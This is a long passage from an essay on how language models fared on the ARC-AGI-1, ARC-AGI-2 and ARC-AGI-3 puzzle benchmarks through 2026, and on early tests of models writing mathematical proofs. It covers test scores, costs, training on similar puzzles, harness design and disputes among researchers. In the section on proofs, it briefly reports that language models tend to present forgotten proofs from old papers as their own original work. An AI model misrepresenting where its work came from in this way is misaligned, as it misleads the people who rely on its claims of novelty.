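| December 2024 | o1, low to high effort | Semi-private | 20.5–35% |

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, tried combinations of simple grid operations until one turned every example input into the right output. It used no neural network. The wall puzzle takes about three operations: cutting the grid at the wall, flipping the right half and laying it over the left. If the program had 100 operations to choose from, there would be a million possible sequences of three, and a computer can check them all quickly. There would be a trillion sequences of six, so this kind of search soon becomes impractical.

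When Chollet and colleagues reviewed the 2020 entries, they found that 49 percent of the private puzzles had been solved by at least one team, nearly all by such searches. They concluded that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 gave no useful information about progress toward AGI. People had therefore found the shortcuts Chollet worried about before any language model did well on the test.

For four years language models did much worse than these searches. Chollet and colleagues argued that this was because a trained network relates new situations to ones it saw in training and doesn't adapt to anything truly new. They wrote that models had become bigger between 2020 and early 2024 without becoming more general, and that progress toward AGI had stalled.

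Contestants in 2024 found ways to make language models adapt to each puzzle. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept the ones that worked. This approach scored 43 percent. MindsAI and others used test-time training, which gives a model a little extra training on each puzzle's examples. Program search and direct prediction of the answer grid tended to solve different puzzles, so the best systems, including Berman's, combined them.

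Reasoning models did less well at first. ARC Prize, the organization that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the contests, published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* in September 2024. It described o1 as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning" and predicted that systems like o1 would still struggle with problems that require new reasoning on the spot. The full version of o1, released that December, scored up to 35 percent, according to ARC Prize. That was below both the best contest entries and what brute force could have achieved in 2020.

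### The announcement of December 20

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3. ARC Prize had tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. With six tries at each puzzle, it scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private set of 100 puzzles. With 1,024 tries, which took about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5 percent. On a set this size, a score of 75 percent has a standard error of about four points, so luck can't explain a jump of 40 points over o1.

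In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet conceded that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on these puzzles. He called the result a genuine breakthrough that brute force could not explain, and wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

François Chollet did not consider o3 to be AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles, which he took as a sign of fundamental differences from human intelligence. People would solve the puzzles for about $5 each, far less than o3 cost. He expected a harder version of the test, then in preparation, to bring o3's score below 30 percent even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95 percent. In his view, AGI will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary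 people and hard for AI. This fits ARC Prize's definition of AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By that definition, a high score isn't enough, because the amount of practice the system needed also matters.

Chollet's interpretation of o3 roughly matched an idea he had suggested as early as 2019, that a neural network guiding a search through possible programs might solve ARC. In his account, a language model stores millions of small programs and a prompt fetches one of them, but earlier models could not combine them into a new program for a new puzzle. He thought o3 combined them by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which were promising. He noted that o3's "programs" were written in ordinary language, so the system couldn't run them to check that they worked.

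Chollet's account of o3, like Kambhampati's of o1, rests on a guess about how a secret system works. Chollet also wrote that o3 proved "architecture is everything", which is hard to establish without knowing o3's architecture. Melanie Mitchell, who had run the tests with altered alphabets, quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought that o3 might be a single language model writing a long answer, with no separate search. If Lambert is right, the claim that language models can't adapt to new puzzles was wrong, or at least applied only to base models.

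His narrower claim, that making base models bigger would not be enough, held up better. In June 2025, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, two large models answering directly, still scored only 5.5 and 4.4 percent.

### How Marcus and Mitchell responded

In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, Marcus called the best results "truly impressive". But he argued that passing ARC might be necessary for AGI and was certainly not sufficient, and noted that Chollet had said much the same. OpenAI had chosen what to show, and outsiders couldn't yet try the model. Marcus suspected that o3 would work in areas such as mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a developer can generate huge numbers of practice problems, and would be unreliable elsewhere.

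Passing a test that is necessary but not sufficient for AGI still provides evidence. If AGI requires passing ARC, then o3's result removed one reason for thinking that such systems were far from AGI, though Marcus was right that it left the other reasons in place.

Mitchell was more interested in how o3 had solved the puzzles. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after the announcement, she wrote that she had liked ARC because of three assumptions behind it: a solver should need little or no training on such puzzles, learn each one from a few examples, and not use vast amounts of computation. The best contest entries of 2024 had violated all three. She thought o3 violated at least the one about computation, though she found its performance "quite amazing".

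She also asked whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles or had found rules that happened to give the right answers. She recalled a network that had become very good at the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network did far worse, so it had probably not learned what a paddle was. Mitchell proposed testing o3 on variations of the puzzles it had solved and on the same ideas in other settings. Counting correct grids can't settle this question, and later studies took it up by examining the rules models use on grid puzzles.

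### Whether practice explains the score

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 300 of the public training puzzles, or 75 percent. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, complained that the livestream had not made this clear. A viewer might have thought the model saw only a few examples, as a person would. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion by saying the company had not targeted the test. Marcus accepted that the training was within the rules. He objected mainly that nobody had tested a version without this training for comparison, and Chollet publicly agreed.

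Training on the 300 puzzles was targeted practice rather than contamination, since none of them were in the test and each test puzzle has its own rule. The practice still matters because Chollet's definition measures skill gained relative to experience, and practice counts as experience. A person who solves the wall puzzle without practice has learned more efficiently than a system that first practiced on 300 others.

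The semi-private puzzles could also have leaked, because OpenAI's earlier models had already taken the test. Chollet and colleagues check for overfitting by comparing scores on the semi-private and public evaluation sets, and treat a gap of more than ten points as suspicious. o3-preview scored 82.8 percent on the public set with six tries and 91.5 percent with 1,024, about seven and four points above its semi-private scores. These small gaps are reassuring. The check would not detect a model trained on both sets, but nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI did this.

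### What the computation bought

The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles and the larger one 5.7 billion. Both used about 56,000 tokens per try, so the larger run gave the model more tries rather than longer ones. As Mitchell understood it, the system submitted the answers that came up most often.

The 172-fold increase in computation amounts to about 7.4 doublings, each of which added an average of roughly 1.6 points. The extra tries nearly halved the share of puzzles o3-preview got wrong, from 24.3 to 12.5 percent. With six tries, o3-preview already had most of its lead over earlier models.

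Mitchell at first called this "brute-force compute", then withdrew the term because the model generates promising candidates instead of trying everything. Ten colors can fill 40 cells in 10^40 ways, so 1,024 blind guesses would be useless, which supports her correction. The model did not find out which of its tries were right before the answers were submitted, but it could check a proposed rule against the examples, as a person would.

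The cost is uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 per puzzle. It raised the estimate to about $200 using the price of o1-pro, another OpenAI model, and later lowered it to about $26 using the price of o3-pro. The contest's limit was $10,000 for 100 puzzles, or $100 per puzzle, so the run was well under the limit at $26 but at twice the limit at $200. By the latest estimate, the larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle.

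By any of these estimates, o3-preview cost more than a person, but Chollet's 2019 formula doesn't include computation, which he mentioned only as something one might also want to minimize. A system that thinks for a very long time about three examples can still be an efficient learner in his original sense if it learns a lot from little information. Cost reflects a different kind of efficiency, which matters a great deal to anyone paying for the system but is less relevant to whether it can reason. ARC Prize now sensibly reports cost alongside every score, since *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

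### Seeing a grid and reading one

People see an ARC puzzle as a colored picture, while a language model usually gets a string of digits. In the string for the wall puzzle, a cell and the one directly below it are nine digits apart, plus any separators. In the largest grids, they are 30 digits apart. The OpenAI employee who wrote *Beating ARC the hard way* doubted that most people could solve the text version.

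In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar examined how puzzle size affects performance by sorting the public puzzles by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles and poorly on those with more than about 512 cells, while o3 coped with up to roughly 4,096. The paid online workers' results showed no such pattern, so the bigger puzzles were apparently not harder to reason about. Compared with the average worker, o3 did better on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

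Bober-Irizar then took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved on its first try and doubled every row and column. The rule stayed the same, but each grid had four times as many cells. o1-mini solved only 8 of the enlarged puzzles. Some drop was expected, since models don't always repeat a success. When he retested 57 puzzles that ARC Prize had recorded as solved by o1-mini, it solved 39 again, or 68 percent. At that rate it would have solved about 27 of the enlarged ones.

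Part of the difficulty is that every cell must be right, so the chance of an error grows with the size of the grid, as it does with the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each cell right 99.9 percent of the time will get a 900-cell answer entirely right only 41 percent of the time. Bober-Irizar found cases where o3 clearly had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

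Bober-Irizar's results weaken both the original argument from ARC and the case for excitement about o3. Most of the puzzles have around 1,024 cells, so a model that can't keep track of grids that large will score close to zero even if it reasons well about small ones. The low scores up to 2024 were therefore weaker evidence that models couldn't reason than Chollet and colleagues assumed. Once a model can handle grids that large, it will seem to improve enormously, even if its reasoning has improved only moderately. Bober-Irizar also offered a counterargument, that it is reasonable to expect a generally intelligent system to handle a long list of digits. But failing to do so is a different weakness from being unable to learn a new rule.

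### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the public version could take images as well as text, used less computation, and had further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the puzzles from the internet. It scored 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles before timing out, so ARC Prize published no official score.

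Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, compared the affair to Theranos, the company that faked its blood tests. He was right that customers could not buy what OpenAI had shown in December. But ARC Prize had run the December test itself, and a lower score from a different model with less computation doesn't show that the earlier score was false. Marcus also wrote that, if the measures were the same, a group at MIT had arguably beaten the released o3 with a score of 61 percent. The measures were different, because the MIT group's score in the low sixties was on the public puzzles. On the semi-private puzzles, the group scored 47.5 percent and o3 scored 53 percent.

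By June 2025 ARC Prize had a complete run of the released o3 at high effort. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* gives the model's score as 60.8 percent, at 50 cents per puzzle. The 15-point gap between this and o3-preview's 75.7 percent could come from the practice puzzles, the computation or any of the other changes, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects. The released model's score still addresses part of Marcus's objection. Without direct training on ARC, and for a tenth of what a person would charge, the model scored far above o1's 35 percent and GPT-4o's 5 percent. Practice on the 300 puzzles therefore can't account for most of the improvement between 2024 and 2025.

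### 97.5 percent

Chollet had already written in December 2024 that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate good systems from better ones. A combination of cheap contest entries could solve 81 percent of the private set. On July 24, 2026, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5 percent on the semi-private set at both high and maximum effort. At maximum effort, it missed 5 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. The two people who first tried the private set had scored 97 and 98 percent, though the private and semi-private sets may not be equally difficult.

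Skeptics can no longer cite ARC-AGI-1 as a test that language models fail, and little support remains for the claim that such systems can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It is less clear what the score implies beyond grid puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the original puzzles to test whether a model that produces the right grid can also apply the rule to closely related problems. Chollet and his colleagues had meanwhile moved on to ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which drops the fixed examples.

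## Interactive and harder puzzles: ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, three months after OpenAI's o3-preview did well on the original puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the colored grids but has harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released a year later, consists of small video games that the player has to figure out without instructions. Language models scored close to zero on each test at first, but they overtook the average person on ARC-AGI-2 within about a year and on ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

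### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes several faults in the original test. Brute-force search could solve about half of the private puzzles. Contestants had used the same 100 private puzzles since 2020 and had received about 10,000 scores on them. Teams could learn a little from each score about which changes to their programs helped, so the programs could gradually adapt to those particular puzzles. The public evaluation puzzles were easier than the private ones, and nobody had tested people on the private puzzles under consistent conditions.

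ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles: public, semi-private and private. The designers removed every puzzle that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. Most of the old puzzles had a single rule, such as "objects fall down", while the new ones usually combine several. In one new puzzle, small colored rectangles act as a key. If a red rectangle has two holes, every shape with two holes should become red. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the color of an outline determines which side. In a third, the position of each object depends on where the previous one went, so the solver must work in order.

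ARC Prize (2025) designed the new puzzles after studying what reasoning models got wrong. On the puzzle with the key, the models looked for symmetry and reflections but never treated the rectangles as symbols. The first scores are hard to interpret because the designers based the test partly on current models' mistakes. GPT-3's results on the prompts that Marcus and Davis wrote for it are hard to interpret for the same reason.

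The human testing was much better than before. ARC Prize paid 407 people $115 to $150 for each 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved. It kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, so people score 100 percent as a group. The average person solved 60 percent, at a cost of about $17 per puzzle. Experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles made no clear difference to people's scores.

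### From 3 to 95 percent

| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5, a base model | 0.0% | $0.29 |
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner (private set) | 24% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | – |
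| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 90.4% | – |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

Chollet had predicted in December 2024 that a harder test would bring o3 below 30 percent, and the version OpenAI released scored 3.0 percent, or about four puzzles out of 120. Chollet and his colleagues treat anything below 5 percent as noise, so this score isn't evidence that o3 was better than the 2020 contest's winning search program, which scored 1.6 percent.

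Scores rose quickly from late 2025. The company Poetiq wrote a harness that had Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and revise it repeatedly. This raised the score by 23 points and the cost per puzzle 38-fold. In early 2026 a single Google product scored much higher, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent, and ARC Prize noted that it cost slightly more than earlier leaders. GPT-5.6 had solved two or three more puzzles two weeks before. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that model's cost per puzzle negligible.

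### Color names that nobody had supplied

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that leading models were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "accidentally or intentionally". They meant that the models had seen so much similar material that even new puzzles were somewhat familiar to them.

Their evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colors for 3 and 6, but ARC Prize gives models the grids as digits, and its prompt mentions neither the test nor any colors. Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so Gemini had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training and recognized the format.

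That doesn't show that Google prepared Gemini for the test. The public puzzles are widely available online, along with code that displays them in color, and knowing the color names doesn't help anyone find a rule. The more serious charge is that developers trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could do this. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. The developer can repeat this for millions of puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues believe that something like this has happened, but they haven't shown that any company did it, and they admit that they can't measure how much it raised scores.

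The contest winner, NVARC, provides better evidence that such practice works. It trained a small model with 4 billion parameters on artificial puzzles, then trained it a little more during the test. It scored 24 percent, eight times o3's score in May. The contest allows this targeted training, but it means that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 could come from extensive practice rather than efficient learning.

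The ARC team concluded more broadly that reasoning models can handle unfamiliar problems only in areas their training has covered well, and that people's reasoning isn't limited in this way. Testing this would require putting the models in a setting with little or no practice material.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched on March 25, 2026, has 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn, the player can press one of five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Models get the prompt "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." They get no explanation of how to win, and human testers got no more information than the models.

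The test is meant to measure exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player has to explore by trying the keys, then model the game by working out how the container's position affects where the paint goes. Goal-setting means guessing that the small picture in the top left corner is the target. The player then has to plan and carry out moves that reproduce the picture.

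Each game has at least six levels. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the private games unlike the 25 public ones, so that practicing on the public ones would help less.

### The human baseline and the score

About ten members of the public tried each game once, without training, at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarized the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." But the human score means that somebody can finish each game, while the AI score depends on how many moves the model needs.

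ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the public games, of which 145, or 42 percent, ended with the whole game finished. All 10 people who played the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. These results don't fit Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90 percent.

For each level that a model completes, ARC Prize counts the model's actions, a, and compares them with h, the number of actions that the median person needed. This median includes only people who completed the level. The level score is

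S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Suppose the median person finished a level in 10 actions. A model that also takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets (10/20)² = 25 percent, and one that takes 50 gets 4 percent. In the paper's example, a model takes 100 actions and gets 1 percent. But in official runs, ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human number, so that model would be stopped at 50 actions and get nothing. A model that takes 5 actions gets 1.15² = 132 percent, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 percent.

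Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 21. A model that completes only level 1, and does so at human speed, therefore scores 1/21, or 4.8 percent. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on early levels doesn't make up for failing later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

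Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level of every game with twice as many moves as people would score only 25 percent. On launch day, a Hacker News thread started by lairv repeated complaints about this and about the original baseline, which used the second-best person instead of the median. ARC Prize switched to the median in April and raised the cap on each level from 100 to 115 percent. It reported that the changes added about half a point to scores, so they can't explain the much larger gains that followed.

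### The first scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. Finishing only the opening levels at human speed would have earned nearly 5 percent in a six-level game, so these models had trouble even with the tutorial levels.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined why these two models, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent respectively, did no better than earlier ones. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts. In ka59, it finished the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea and got stuck on the second. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout. ARC Prize concluded that the models noticed what individual moves did but couldn't build these observations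 into a model of the game, a criticism much like the one Marcus had made of GPT-3.

On July 9, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and became the first verified leading model to finish a whole game. Alberto put the cost of the full run at close to $20,000. He said that if the trend continued, models would saturate the test by the end of the year, and he suspected that reaching 50 percent would depend more on the software around the model than on greater intelligence. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on July 24, although ARC Prize only had time to test it at high effort.

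### What the harness forgot

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could barely play these games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on July 29, they traced part of the problem to the official harness, which worked as follows:

1. The model receives the current grid as text, together with a record of earlier grids, moves and its own replies.
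2. It reasons privately, then writes a reply with one action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and saves the reply, but discards the private reasoning.
4. Once the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. A player who needs 60 moves to understand a game could no longer see the grids from the first moves. It would also have to work out the game again each turn from brief notes.

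OpenAI changed two settings to the ones it uses in its own products. The model's private reasoning now stayed in the record, and when the record grew too long, the model replaced it with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the same games.

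This weakens ARC Prize's diagnosis from May, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move will have trouble applying what it learned on one level to the next. But the harness did keep the models' notes, and forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, where it kept using a wrong theory.

In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the ARC team limited official scores to a plain harness because people could build their own knowledge of the games into other harnesses. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one public game but left it at 0 on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded to OpenAI by distinguishing harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings available to every customer. He considered the general settings fair as long as ARC Prize reported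 them along with the cost.

The Decoder's headline comparison is unreliable because Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol had scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize had decided to report scores from two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory management features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, gives these results for the 55 semi-private games.

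| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best run cost about $342 per game, compared with roughly $13 plus bonuses for a person. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

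One interpretation is that the setup produced Astra's high score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. She also criticized the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, because ARC Prize had tested Sol with the standard harness. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it has to decide what is worth writing down.

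The other reading is that the standard harness had been handicapping the models. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and memory is not usually considered an outside aid for people. The adapter contains no information about the games. It gives the model back something close to the memory that every person in the study had, so it makes ARC Prize's comparison between people and models fairer.

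The result Constantin emphasized can also support this reading. If "none" really switches off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, and the jump from 35.2 to 96.7 percent must have come mainly from a better record of the game. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with effort set to "none" than to "low", probably because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

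The setup can't account for the whole improvement. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra in two months. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two memory features, it reached only 38.3 percent on the public games. Poor memory had held down scores before September, but Astra was also far better than Sol at working out the games.

### Fewer moves than people

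In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. In August 2025, after a trial with a few early games, ARC Prize had written that action efficiency showed "a clear divide" between people and AI. It assumed that even a model that finished a game would need far more exploration than a person. In September it acknowledged that this assumption was wrong for leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

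Counting actions favors the model in one respect. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, regardless of how many moves they took, and asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes. Pressing a key to see what happens takes a second, so it made sense for them to experiment freely. Astra could reason at length before each move without the reasoning counting as an action. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much each side thought per move rather than how much it learned from each one.

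But skeptics can't easily dismiss the measure on these grounds. The ARC team chose it in advance as the fairest way to compare learning in people and machines, and expected it to favor people.

### Astra's notes

ARC Prize was most impressed by the notes Astra wrote while playing. In the game s5i5, the player extends, shortens and rotates colored mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the color numbers of two mechanisms. Another note listed each control's coordinates and effect. In wa30, Astra tracked the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything.

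Other models had written notes like these, but ARC Prize found Astra's more precise and compact. They record what each control does, the current state of the game and which moves should come next, information that Opus 4.7 had failed to put together in May. Outsiders can't tell from the notes how much Astra's best scores depended on the notation, because the adapter also preserved reasoning they can't read.

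In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs using a harness called PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as a result for the model and its tools together, because people in the study had no such help.

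### Other models, and the question of practice

Other companies caught up within ten weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores, without separating the two harnesses.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
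| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores within about two points of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but trails it by 70 points on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may explain part of the ARC-AGI-3 gap, but a model can evidently become very good at grid puzzles without being able to figure out a simple game. We would expect this if practice on similar puzzles had raised many of the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

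The same suspicion applies to ARC-AGI-3. In July, a reader of Alberto's essay argued that even a score of 100 percent would mean nothing, because developers would reach it by building large collections of similar games. The designers had also worried about this. But ARC Prize's post on Astra gives no evidence of it comparable to Gemini's color names, and describes the model as "meaningful progress towards generalization".

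ARC Prize usually checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. This comparison is hard to interpret for ARC-AGI-3 because the public games are easier than the private ones according to the April paper, but harder than the semi-private ones according to the current testing policy.

Astra's result is hard to reconcile with the ARC team's claim that models can reason only in areas their training covered. Either developers trained on enough similar games to cover this area, or the models can now learn a new kind of task from scratch. If training on existing video games and puzzles was enough preparation, the claim still holds, but "covering an area" is then so broad a term that people's own experience would count as coverage too.

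### Whether the caveats came first

According to Constantin, OpenAI used the 99.9 percent score to declare the era of AGI. ARC Prize did not make that declaration, and wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this in September. It explained that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real-world problems.

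This caveat was consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, since a few dozen grid games can't cover every skill. But some of its other statements had encouraged a stronger reading. ARC Prize had written on an earlier page that we can declare the arrival of AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and in April it presented ARC-AGI-3 as its first formal measure of learning efficiency. It also called its human results "the receipt" showing that AGI had not arrived. Given Astra's scores, ARC Prize can no longer use those results as evidence that AGI hasn't arrived, though the scores don't prove that it has.

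Gary Marcus (2026) responded on the day of the announcement in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the system impressive and probably a genuine advance. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was creating and using symbolic models of the world, which he had campaigned for over nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in a bet he had made in 2024.

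Marcus had offered most of this interpretation before Astra passed. After the o3 result, he said that success on ARC was not sufficient for AGI and asked how well such systems would do outside areas where developers can generate practice problems.

It is less clear whether the result vindicates Marcus. He had long argued that good reasoning requires explicit symbols, and Astra's notes fit that view. But he had also argued that neural networks trained on text lack models of the world and need to be combined with symbolic software. In the standard harness, Astra had no code to run and no symbolic software supplied by ARC Prize, yet it scored 62.7 percent. If OpenAI hasn't built such software into Astra itself, then a language model learned to write and use these symbols through training. That would support Marcus's view that reasoning requires symbols but count against his view of what language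 models can learn. Marcus pointed out that outsiders don't know how Astra works, so he couldn't yet tell which of his two views the result had vindicated.

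## Mathematical proof and new discoveries as a test

An unsolved problem in mathematics has no answer key to practice with, whereas a developer can build thousands of practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3. A proof also fails if a single step is wrong. In March 2025, language models could barely write a correct proof for a high school contest. By the end of 2026, they had helped to settle two of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and skeptics were disputing what that showed.

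### A right answer without a proof

Most mathematics benchmarks ask only for a final answer, because a program can grade it. Problem 5 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best high school students, shows what such grading misses. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

[C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the formula becomes (1 + 2^k + 1) / 3, which gives 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 as k goes from 1 to 4. Anyone who tries these cases will guess that the answer is the even numbers, and the guess is right. Proving that every even k works for every n is much harder, but a test of final answers would give the guess full marks.

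A new theorem also has the advantage that a model can't, in principle, have copied it, but someone has to check that it is new. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that language models tend to find forgotten proofs in old papers and present them as original. One recent proof from the start-up Axiom Math turned out to have been found this way.

### Six contest problems in March 2025

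*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading reasoning models on the six USAMO problems within hours of the contest, so the models could not have seen them in training. Each model tried each problem four times. The four graders had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of 7, so a perfect total was 42. The researchers later added five more models. They also had o3-mini grade the solutions using the marking scheme and a correct proof.

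| Model | Points from people | Percent | Points from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 30.0% | 18.4 |
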